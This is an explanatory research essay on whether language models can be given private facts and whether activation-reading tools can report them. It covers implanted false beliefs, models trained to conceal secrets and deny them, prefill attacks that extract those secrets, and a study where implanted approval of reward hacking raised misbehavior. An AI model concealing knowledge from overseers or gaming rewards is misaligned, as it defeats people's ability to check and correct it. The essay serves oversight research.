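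A third approach edits the weights directly. AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues tested, treats part of one layer as a store that links subjects to facts about them. It finds a layer that holds the existing fact, records the network's activity for the subject and for the old and new answers, and computes a change to the weights that links the subject to the new answer. It restricts this change to directions that should not affect how the model processes other text.

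This method suits simple changes, such as replacing Paris with Rome as the capital of France, but a detailed story has to be cut into single sentences first. Short sentences lose the context that ties the story together, and long ones blur the activity that the method needs to record. Slocum and colleagues gave it many rewordings of each claim, but this didn't consistently improve the results. An invented company is also difficult, because the model has no earlier fact about it for the method to locate and replace.

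### Testing how deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues judge an implanted fact by whether the model uses it in tasks only loosely related to it, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and kept the most effective set.

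One of the false facts was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. To test whether the model used this fact in distantly related tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. Another language model judged whether each response fit the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses. Prompted models and SDF models both used most of the false facts in such tasks, while edited models mostly did not. SDF models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

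Beliefs instilled by SDF held up better under challenge than beliefs instilled by prompting. In one test, the instructions warned the model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to answer from common sense. A model prompted to believe that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 then correctly answered that they had rejected it, while the SDF model still said it had passed. SDF models also tended to miss the error when asked to find the mistake in a passage containing their false fact, and in four-turn debates they defended the fact with details from the synthetic documents.

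Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the false beliefs of Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. The model changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. Slocum and colleagues caution that current models may not have learned to use reasoning to question what they believe.

A simulated web search that returned a full account of the truth did weaken the beliefs. But a search that returned the false account moved a model without the implanted facts toward the falsehood by a comparable amount. The result is therefore better evidence that models readily defer to text in their context than that the implanted facts were weak.

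Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the models' activations to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. A fact passed if the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the original fact as false. Most facts implanted by SDF passed, but so did most facts implanted by prompting. Since prompted models easily dropped those facts when challenged, passing this probe is weak evidence of deep belief.

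A stricter test looks for any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. They included the implanted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing traces of synthetic training. The table combines the probe's results with those of the behavioral tests.

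| Kind of false fact | Number tested in the large model | Example | Result of SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Survives most challenges, and the strict probe detects none |
| Recent event within the training data | 5 | Kansas voters approved the 2022 amendment | Survives most challenges, and the strict probe detects two of five |
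| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Survives most challenges, but the strict probe detects it |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fails under challenge, and the strict probe detects it |

Training failed mainly on the facts in the last row, and some of these failures were only partial. The model given an altered law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues showed models full accounts of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely, neither SDF nor prompting reliably made them choose the most blatant falsehoods. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted success well, explaining around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

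This is encouraging for private facts. Facts about the Calder Line, or about invented people like those Li and colleagues used, contradict nothing the model has read. The closest comparison is the first row of the table, where SDF did best. But that result is less impressive than it looks, because the real events were surprising and the model often favored the false versions before any training. An experimenter should therefore ask an untouched copy of the model the same questions. If that copy already gives the correct answer, that the Calder Line rests on Tuesdays, the same answer after training is not evidence that training implanted the fact.

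### Supplying the fact in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that believes whatever fact appears between two special markers in its prompt. Each training example opens with a fact between the markers, followed by a synthetic document that treats the fact as true, and the model learns to predict the document. After training, an experimenter can put a fact the model has never seen between the markers and use the model as an ordinary chat model.

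Training Qwen3-8B on 100 facts raised its belief in facts outside the training set, measured with simple questions, from 0.09 to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. Multiplying the number of training facts by a given factor raised belief by about the same amount each time. This method would suit a knowledge gap well because labelers need not see the prompt and the experimenter could write a new answer key for every test. The setup resembles the long-document version of sandwiching, in which the model reads text that its labelers do not.

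However, the model may only be following the markers, so Sutradhar and Roger also counted how often it followed a fact without attributing it to the prompt in its answer or reasoning. On unseen facts from the same generator as the training facts, this rate rose from about 54% with 100 training facts to 76% with 4,000. On 50 false claims from two public data sets, it rose from 16% to 60%. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, followed the facts about 90% of the time, but it followed them without attributing them to the prompt in at most 20% of answers.

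Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a fact without mentioning its source. The measured rate of belief rose further, but it would also have risen if the model had only learned not to mention the prompt. They needed evidence that did not depend on what the model wrote, so they looked for signs that it was internally marking the fact as false.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a network into words. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector of activity at layer $\ell$ while the network processes token $t$. The lens fits a matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates how activity at that layer affects the final layer, and then uses the model's own last step, $U$, to turn the result into a ranking of words. The falsity readout is the average number of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese, among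 the top ten:

$$F_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\#\big\{\text{falsity words in the top ten of } U(J_\ell h_{\ell,t})\big\}$$

The readout averaged 0.534 over the middle layers just after the original model had read a false fact between the markers, and 0.007 after a true one. An ordinary SDF model scored 0.006 on the falsehood it had learned and 0.324 on falsehoods that other models had learned, so SDF had not removed its general ability to detect falsehoods. The model trained to believe its prompt scored 0.013 on false facts and 0.010 on true ones.

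A low readout could also mean that training had changed the network so much that the lens no longer worked, but this is unlikely because fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results. Sutradhar and Roger's test of false statements placed in the prompt without the markers is more troubling. For these statements, the readout fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. For false statements inside the markers, it fell from 1.46 to almost zero. Training had made the models less likely to represent false statements as false anywhere in the system prompt, and least likely between the markers. The models may have come to believe the marked facts, or they may have stopped assessing whether marked text is true.

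If the readout measured belief, the model should abandon facts with higher scores more easily when a user objects. Before the reinforcement learning, Sutradhar and Roger found no such relationship across 80 facts (a correlation of 0.03). Afterwards, the expected relationship appeared, with a correlation of −0.37. The readout clearly separates models that reject a fact from models that accept it, but it is less reliable for measuring how firmly a given model believes a fact.

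### A role, a reflex or a belief

A model might answer correctly about the Calder Line without believing the answer, because a few words trigger a stock reply or because it is playing a character from a world where the company exists. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why these possibilities are hard to rule out. They treat a system as believing something to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps us predict what it will do. The prediction also depends on what the system wants, so an observer who knows two out of belief, desire and action can make a reasonable guess at the third. An honesty test uses this reasoning to infer a model's reporting habits from its answers, so the experimenter first has to establish what the model believes.

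Smith and colleagues give three reasons why this is harder with language models than with animals. An animal's wants are fairly easy to guess, while a model's are disputed. An animal's actions can contradict its signals, but a chat model only produces text. A model's beliefs can also change with its prompt.

Similar instructions seemed to produce a role in one case and something closer to a belief in another when researchers tested Google's Gemini models. One prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility beneath the White House, with the president questioning it about a security breach. It replied with stage directions about its rigid posture, as if writing fiction, and it almost always stopped role-playing when told to. Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and researchers found it very difficult to make it stop claiming this.

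Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would give models beliefs that researchers could take for granted. They concluded that it doesn't, because checking whether a model holds an implanted belief requires the same tests as checking any other belief. They cite Slocum and colleagues' mixed results as a good example of what such checking involves.

Some of those results do count against the simplest alternatives. If a model stated an implanted fact only in reaction to certain words, surrounding a question with provocative but unrelated clauses should disrupt it, but up to ten such clauses made no difference to SDF models. Slocum and colleagues also compared SDF models with a model they had told to pretend a fact was true. That model did well on direct questions but often abandoned the fact when told to examine its reasoning. When a false answer would cause real harm, it also abandoned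 many of the more plausible facts, which SDF models kept to more often.

Training can also teach a model to act as if a fact is true without making it believe the fact. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose instructions described a set of facts as false and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the facts. By contrast, putting a warning at the top of each synthetic document that its contents were false hardly weakened belief, except in the most blatant falsehoods. They suspect that an explicit instruction to pretend teaches the model to play a character it can stop playing. If so, documents are safer than role-play for implanting private facts, although a model that never dropped the role would also pass all these tests.

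Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collect many answers and test whether one underlying degree of belief accounts for all of them, rather than attacking a single answer. Their cases concern uncertain matters, including whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and what results social science experiments produced.

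For each of 500 cases in each area, a model gave 16 responses. Some were estimates of probability, and others were decisions, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder represent the model's belief about a case by a number $z$ between 0 and 1. For a yes/no decision $j$, they assume that

$$\operatorname{logit}P(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

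where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A stronger belief always makes the decision more likely, $\alpha_j$ sets how much belief the decision requires, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the model switches from no to yes. They estimate $z$ from some of the responses and use it to predict the others. If the model had no stable view of the case, the predictions would fail.

For the most capable models, the method correctly ordered pairs of cases with different responses roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined, so asking directly was a good way to measure the belief behind their decisions.

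These results weaken the blanket claim that language models have no beliefs to report. They also suggest a better way to check whether a model believes a private fact than asking a few recall questions. An experimenter could ask about the Calder Line in 16 ways, including questions about travel plans and bets, then do the same for a real ferry company of similar obscurity and compare how consistent the two sets of answers are. Smolin and Wilder did not test implanted facts, so their work doesn't show how the two would compare.

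But consistency does not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. A model that always acted on its estimate of the labelers' degree of belief would also fit a single $z$, as would a model that played a role without a slip. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs differ between runs of the same model. When they let a model reason about a case several times and then asked for probabilities, the line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in its answers. So if an experimenter checks belief in one conversation and honesty in another, the model may hold different beliefs in the two.

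### Whether implanted facts work like pretrained ones

A model ordinarily builds up knowledge from scattered mentions during pretraining, before developers train it to act as an assistant. SDF usually comes after both stages and trains the model on thousands of documents that repeat the same claims. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that this order damages the model's beliefs beyond the implanted material. After SDF, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Its estimate for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. The researchers call this reality drift.

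Drift complicates the check for private knowledge. A model that has come to believe in any invented company may answer confidently about the Calder Line without having learned much about it, so the experimenter needs control questions about made-up companies that appear in none of the documents. Drift also affects reporters that read a model's internal state. Nutter and colleagues fitted probes to the original Qwen model and measured how well the probes ranked real things above fictional ones, on a scale where 50 is chance. The score fell from 84 to 65 after SDF, so a probe could misreport a fact partly because implanting the fact had changed the network.

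Their remedy, called grafting, is to run SDF on the network as it stood after pretraining and then add the resulting change in weights, $\Delta$, to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{post}}+\Delta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta+(\theta_{\text{post}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the pretrained weights and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ is the assistant's weights. The right side describes a model that learned the fact before the usual assistant training, except that grafting reuses the old assistant training instead of repeating it. In a test with five false facts, grafting produced slightly weaker belief than ordinary SDF, 82 against 93 on a 100-point scale, but avoided 73% of the drift on made-up names. The probes' score fell only to 75. Grafting makes implanted facts more like pretrained ones, but the remaining drift shows that they still differ.

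An implanted belief can also pass every behavioral test but fail to influence later training as expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking, or cheating on a task to earn its reward, as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view, applied it in related situations and defended it in debate. The researchers then gave the model coding problems with faulty tests that rewarded cheating.

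Models that learn to cheat in this way often start to misbehave elsewhere, but a prompt stating that cheating is acceptable largely prevented this in the same experiment. Models that held the implanted belief misbehaved more, even though the belief should have helped for the same reason as the prompt. They scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misbehavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents or the prompt. Jose and Stastny think it is hard to override a model's existing associations with SDF. When they used SDF to create a new association, between cheating and certain ethical views, later training brought those views out.

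A private fact about a ferry company doesn't contradict anything the model already knows, so it may hold up better. But an honesty experiment also trains the model further after implanting the fact, on answers from labelers who don't know it. None of these studies includes that second step and compares its effect on implanted facts with its effect on pretrained knowledge. Without that comparison, it is hard to interpret a wrong answer about the Tuesday schedule, because the model would give the same answer whether the training had taught it to hide the schedule or had erased a recently implanted fact that would have survived if learned in pretraining.

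Repeating the direct questions after the second round of training would not show whether the model had lost the fact or was concealing it, because it would stop stating the fact in either case. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than what a model asserts. The experimenter could ask for a week's itinerary and check whether the model still avoids a Tuesday crossing. If it does, the fact has survived and the wrong answers reflect how the model reports. If it doesn't, the model may have lost the fact or may be concealing it in its plans as well, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the answer key.

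## Whether a reporter reads private facts or guesses them

When a model's answers are in doubt, an experimenter can look for the fact in its activations instead. A probe can only choose among answers the experimenter fixed in advance. A more flexible tool is a verbalizer, a second language model that receives activations from the model under study (the target) and a question in plain English, and writes an answer. If the target has learned that the Calder Line rests on Tuesdays, a good verbalizer should be able to report this even when the target doesn't.

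But a verbalizer also has its own knowledge. It could answer from that, or work out what text the target was reading and answer from the text. Either shortcut would give right answers to many ordinary questions without revealing anything about what the target knows. Li and colleagues used private facts to find out how much verbalizers depend on these shortcuts.

They tested two kinds of verbalizer. Patchscopes requires no training. It copies the activation at one token of the target's input into a second model, which continues a phrase such as "The country of origin for". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations of every token at one layer. In the main experiments, the target and the verbalizer started as versions of the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B.

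### Answering without the target's knowledge

Earlier studies tested verbalizers on ordinary facts. In one example, the target is given a fragment about paella and the Balearic Islands, and the verbalizer must name the country the dish comes from. Li and colleagues gave the same fragments and questions to a model that received no activations. Across six kinds of question, Llama averaged 0.64 from the text alone, the same as LIT. Ministral scored 0.68 from the text alone and 0.61 with LIT. Patchscopes scored lower than the text alone for both models. A high score on such questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has extracted information from the target's activations.

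Their other control tests whether a verbalizer could recover the text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a model to do only that, using 8.8 million web passages. It reproduced unfamiliar sentences almost word for word when given the activations of every token. When given the activation of a single token, it kept the structure but got details wrong, turning a release date of May 2, 2003 into September 23, 2003. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. It averaged 0.64 with reconstructions from every token, again level with LIT.

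This shows that LIT could reconstruct the text before answering and score just as well, but doesn't prove that it does. Its training does little to encourage anything else, because the training questions have answers that come from the target's context, such as what tone the target was instructed to use. A verbalizer that only recovers the context would do as well on these questions as one that reads the target's knowledge.

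### Invented people

PersonaQA, a dataset by Li and colleagues, tests the verbalizer on facts missing from the text the target reads. They made up 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the target trained on all 36,000 documents. In the test, the target read only "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the verbalizer had to give one of that person's attributes from the target's activations.

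The data come in three versions. In the plausible version, attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the same attributes are reassigned at random, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the invented version, both names and attributes are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table shows how often each method named the right country when the target and verbalizer were both versions of Llama.

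| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the plausible version, LIT scored twice as high as a text-only model that saw only the name. With Ministral the gap was larger, 1.00 against 0.03. Much of the gap probably came from the answer format rather than from reading. An answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and the text-only model often rambled or declined to answer, while LIT had learned in training to be brief.

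A verbalizer that read the target's knowledge should have done about as well on the shuffled facts, since the target had trained on them in the same way. But LIT's score fell to 0.03, and to 0.01 with Ministral. Li and colleagues then compared LIT's answers about the shuffled target with the original, plausible countries, and 94% matched. LIT was naming the country that a person's name suggests, not the one the target had learned. A labeler who saw only the name would guess in the same way, so on these questions LIT answered as a human simulator would, though it wasn't trained to match a labeler.

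On the invented version, every method scored zero on all six attributes. When asked directly, the target recalled 86% of the countries, 92% of the music genres and 50% of the board games, its lowest score, so ignorance can't explain the zeros.

Two results seemed to favor Patchscopes. On the shuffled facts it scored 0.24 for favorite sport and 0.27 for favorite board game, where the text-only model scored 0.03 and zero. But Patchscopes inserts the activation at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn and gets credit if any of the 32 outputs contains the answer. If each output is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ is right is

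$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each output has a 1% chance of being right, a method that gets 32 outputs would score 0.275. To check for this, Li and colleagues also gave the text-only model 32 tries. It scored 0.19 on both sports and board games, and zero on food and drink, where Patchscopes had also scored zero or almost zero. Most of the apparent success was therefore luck. Patchscopes is also unstable. Its average on the ordinary facts changed from 0.38 to 0.49 when the same jobs were run one after another instead of in parallel.

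### Teaching the verbalizer the same facts

Invented answers are useful because a verbalizer that has never seen the word "Zephyrball" won't produce it by luck. But its failure to produce the word is hard to interpret, because it might have detected something in the activations that it had no word for.

Li and colleagues therefore taught the verbalizer about the invented world. They made a larger set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They trained the target on all 200 and the verbalizer on 160, then tested on the remaining 40. They also reversed the gap by pairing this verbalizer with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on these people. A verbalizer that faithfully read this target should score zero, because the target contained no information about them.

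| Attribute | Informed target's own recall | LIT, informed target | LIT, ignorant target | Patchscopes, informed target | Patchscopes, ignorant target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
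| Board game | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Teaching the verbalizer raised its scores from zero to between 0.15 and 0.47. Li and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may need to share the target's training data before it can describe what the target knows. A simpler explanation is that the verbalizer learned the short lists of possible answers, such as the ten sports, and guessed from them. With ten equally common answers, a guesser would get about four of the 40 people right on average, and eight or more right (a score of at least 0.20) about 4% of the time. Over six attributes, at least one score that high would occur by luck more than a fifth of the time. Guessing is easier still when the list is shorter or some answers are more common than others. If a quarter of the people like the same dish, for example, always naming that dish scores 0.25.

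The ignorant target is a better baseline than any of these calculations. The verbalizer can't read the facts from it and has to remember or guess them, so the score includes whatever advantage the verbalizer gets from the lists and from its own memory. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 0.24 with the target that knew the facts and 0.27 with the one that didn't. Patchscopes scored 0.35 and 0.37. The comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that the target's knowledge contributed anything.

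The country row also shows why an experimenter should check each kind of fact separately. The informed target itself recalled only 20% of the countries, so the verbalizer's low score there is very weak evidence about whether it can read private facts.

Verbalizers can also pick up answers from the question. When Li and colleagues reworded questions about ordinary facts without changing their meaning, LIT's accuracy fell by 0.044 on average. It fell further when they added a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the official currency is" followed by the name of another currency. If an overseer's question contains a mistaken belief, the verbalizer may repeat it.

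For future tests, Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when working separately. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, it has probably learned something from them. These questions would form a disagreement set, with the verbalizer in the labeler's place. The test would also need the ignorant target as a control, because inserting any activations might change the verbalizer's answer.

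### Models that keep a secret

Using an ordinary word as the secret avoids the vocabulary problem. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each copy gives hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", but never says it. The training data never contains the word, and the simulated players in it always guess wrong, so the model has to infer the word from the hints it learns to give.

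Asking for the word directly never worked, and more elaborate requests extracted it in 2% of attempts. A separate model that read the hints guessed the word in 55% of attempts, and at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the models. This shows that the models had learned their words, but it also makes the secret a poor test of reading activations, because a good Taboo player could guess the word from the hints. Methods that examined the network's internals and made one guess per attempt found the word at least once in ten attempts for 35% of the models.

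Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) added two kinds of secret that are harder to infer from a conversation. One model behaves as though its user is a woman, or a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another follows an encoded instruction that comes with each request, but won't reveal it. To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required using the secrets. For example, they asked the Taboo models to give hints about a word of their choice, and the models tended to choose the secret word. All three kinds of model did about as well on these tasks as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt.

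The researchers then measured how much each method helped an auditor, a smaller language model that tries to name the secret. The auditor is told what kind of secret to look for. It gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction, with partial credit for guesses close in meaning to the instruction. The baseline is the auditor's score when it is given only a prompt and the model's response, and a method counts as useful if its output raises the score above that.

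When the auditor asked directly for the secret, the most successful methods started a reply for the model, or wrote part of the user's side of the conversation, and let the model continue. They exposed the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. Methods that decoded the model's activations into words or labeled features helped less, though they usually beat the baseline for these two secrets. Almost no method worked on the Taboo models.

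Cywiński and colleagues also ran a version of the ignorant-target control, in which they gave the auditor decoded activations from the original model, which had never learned the secret. These either didn't help the auditor or made it worse, except for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So at least some of the signal came from what the secret-keepers had learned.

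The strength of that signal depended on how the researchers had trained the models. In an earlier draft, the training data for the Taboo and gender models contained nothing unrelated to the secret, and methods that read activations did unrealistically well on Taboo. The researchers then added ten times as much ordinary chat, and most of that advantage disappeared. The first Taboo study had also trained its models on the game alone, which may have made their secret words easier to find. When researchers implant a private fact with narrow training, the reader may be detecting a trace of the fine-tuning that knowledge from pretraining would not leave.

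Experiments with these models test concealment, which differs from simulating a labeler. The experimenters knew the secrets and wrote training examples in which the model withholds them. A Taboo model can't learn to reproduce a labeler's mistaken belief about its word, because no labeler holds one. Training also covers the kind of question that the auditor later asks, so a denial doesn't show how honesty on some subjects generalizes to others.

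The methods that work on secret-keepers may therefore fail on a simulator. Writing the start of the model's reply works because it gets the model past the point where it would refuse. A human simulator doesn't refuse, and if an auditor began its reply with a promise to tell the truth, the simulator could still finish with the labelers' answer. Methods that read activations don't depend on getting past a refusal, so success with them is more relevant to a simulator, but they were the weaker methods here.

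### Readers with broader training

LIT's failure on PersonaQA might reflect its narrow training more than a general limit of verbalizers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and a task of predicting the words before or after the place where the activations come from. The activations all came from an original model. The researchers then applied the verbalizer, without further training, to copies of that model that had since learned new facts.

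The Activation Oracle evaluation used its own shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people. An answer often applied to only three to five of them, so a single guess would be right about 3 to 5% of the time. On the three open-weight models, an untrained verbalizer scored about 5% and an Activation Oracle about 14%. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle scored 35%. Both oracle scores are well above guessing, which weakens the case that verbalizers can only report what they already know. They are also far below the targets' own recall, which exceeded 80% on open questions. Testing the oracle on a copy of the target that had never learned about these people would show how much of the score came from reading the facts.

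On the secret-keepers, Activation Oracles named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations, and scored 59% against 52% on the encoded instruction. The oracle had never trained on a secret-keeper, and the words were ordinary ones that it already knew. But Karvonen and colleagues note that it often guesses wrongly and usually answers even when it has little information, because its training never taught it to express uncertainty. An overseer without an answer key couldn't tell which 21% of the Taboo answers were correct.

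### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Activation Oracles still learn from questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the answers from the main stage of training. A natural language autoencoder has a verbalizer, $V$, which describes an activation $h$ in words, and a reconstructor, $R$, which tries to rebuild the activation from the description $z$ alone. Training reduces the average error

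$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big],\qquad z\sim V(h)$$

No labeler supplies answers here, so the verbalizer has no labeler's errors to match. But the error term rewards descriptions that help rebuild $h$, whether or not they are true. Training also starts from another model's summaries of the target's input, so the verbalizer first practices recovering text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of the tasks they use to measure how informative the descriptions are, so those tasks can't pass the text-only control. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses harder tasks, such as identifying the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Asked in 32 different ways, Qwen3-8B almost always did better with descriptions of four to eight of its own activations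 than with the essay itself. The descriptions therefore brought out information that questioning the model did not, but the writer's native language is not a private fact, because the essay still contains clues to it.

For private facts, the closest test comes from Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took autoencoders trained on original models and applied them to Taboo copies whose secret words the autoencoders had never learned. An experimenter who implants a fact has both copies of the model, so they fed the same neutral prompt $x$ to each and described the difference in activations at token $p$:

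$$\Delta_p(x)=h_p(x;\theta_{\text{tuned}})-h_p(x;\theta_{\text{original}})$$

Subtraction removes most of what comes from the prompt and leaves what fine-tuning changed. Most of the secret words appeared in at least some of the descriptions. The researchers also counted how often descriptions of each secret-keeper mentioned the other models' words. Most words came up far more often for the model that was hiding them, as expected if the autoencoder was reading something specific to that model. The exception was "book", which appeared often for every model and would have counted as a success for the autoencoder without this check.

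The method depends on the tuned copy staying close to the original. For lightly tuned versions of three of the four models tested, the autoencoder rebuilt activations about as well as before or slightly better. It did much worse for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, especially on prompts about the game. It became unusable on a version of Qwen2.5 trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. A reporter built for one model may therefore stop working as that model is trained further, which is when its overseers would most need it.

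Descriptions are also unreliable about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often contain false statements about the input, and that statements about its general theme are more reliable than specific ones. Private facts are usually specific, so a description might correctly mention ferry timetables but give the wrong day for the Calder Line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that false statements stayed about as common throughout training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, however, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behavior.

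One reason, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that reconstruction rewards a description for distinguishing its activation from others, but doesn't directly reward it for being true. In a test with 40 conversations, the correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Telling the correct description from a copy containing one false claim is harder, and the paper conjectures that reconstruction can't do it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar criticism with an example from PersonaQA, where a description could identify Mohammad Aziz perfectly and still place him in the wrong country.

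### When the reader finds nothing

A reporter can fail because it can't read the fact or because the fact isn't in the activations it receives. A model stores what it has learned in its weights and may bring only a small part of it into its activations at any moment. For example, a target given only "My name is Gravos Brixuna" can process it without recalling his favorite board game.

Cywiński and colleagues give the same explanation for the Taboo models. A model can refuse to reveal its secret without thinking of it, so the word is present in only some of the conversations. Location also matters. Activation Oracles found secrets more often halfway through the target's layers than three-quarters of the way through. For the autoencoders, the most informative tokens came before the user's message, and the least informative came at the start of the assistant's reply. Experimenters can search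 for the best layer and token by trial and error, but choosing them by score means using the answer key to build the reporter.

If a probe trained on correct answers succeeds on people it wasn't trained on, the fact is present in the activations, and a verbalizer that misses it has failed to read it. In the larger invented data set, Li and colleagues trained probes on layer 15 activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes scored between 0.18 and 0.38, no better overall than the verbalizers. But each probe was trained on only 160 people, with 4,096 activation values per person, so it could have missed facts that were there.

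The targets' own answers don't settle the question either. Karvonen and colleagues' targets answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same people, which is close to chance. This suggests that the targets had memorized sentences more than learned usable knowledge. Yet for Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the targets did, so the activations may have contained information that the targets failed to use. If a probe and a verbalizer both fail to find a fact at a layer, the fact is more likely to be absent there, but it could still be present in a form that neither has learned to read.

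## Synthetic worlds with variables the labelers cannot see

A model that learns a private fact gets it from documents someone wrote. Christiano's worry about the French test was about knowledge that a model works out for itself and no person has put into words. An experimenter can produce such knowledge on a small scale by training a model on a synthetic world.

The experimenter writes a program that generates situations, such as burglaries, poker hands or planetary orbits. Because the program sets every variable, it can save the true values as an answer key. It also generates observations, such as camera pictures, bets or positions in the sky, and a predictor trains on those alone. The experimenter hopes that the predictor will have to infer what caused the observations in order to predict them well. Labelers, often simulated by a short rule, see only some of the observations, and a reporter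 trains on their answers about the hidden variables.

### A small vault world

Suppose the program leaves a diamond in its vault in 90% of scenes. In the other 10%, a thief takes it, and half of the thieves first loop the camera so it replays a normal picture. Labelers see only the picture. The predictor also reads the building's network log, where looping the camera leaves traces that the labelers can't interpret.

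| Scene | Share of scenes | Picture | Labelers and human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 90% | Normal | Safe | Safe |
| Theft, camera working | 5% | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft, camera looped | 5% | Normal | Safe | Stolen |

A labeler who knows these rates and sees a normal picture can work out how likely the diamond is to be safe:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{normal})=\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.10\times 0.5}=\frac{0.90}{0.95}\approx 95\%$$

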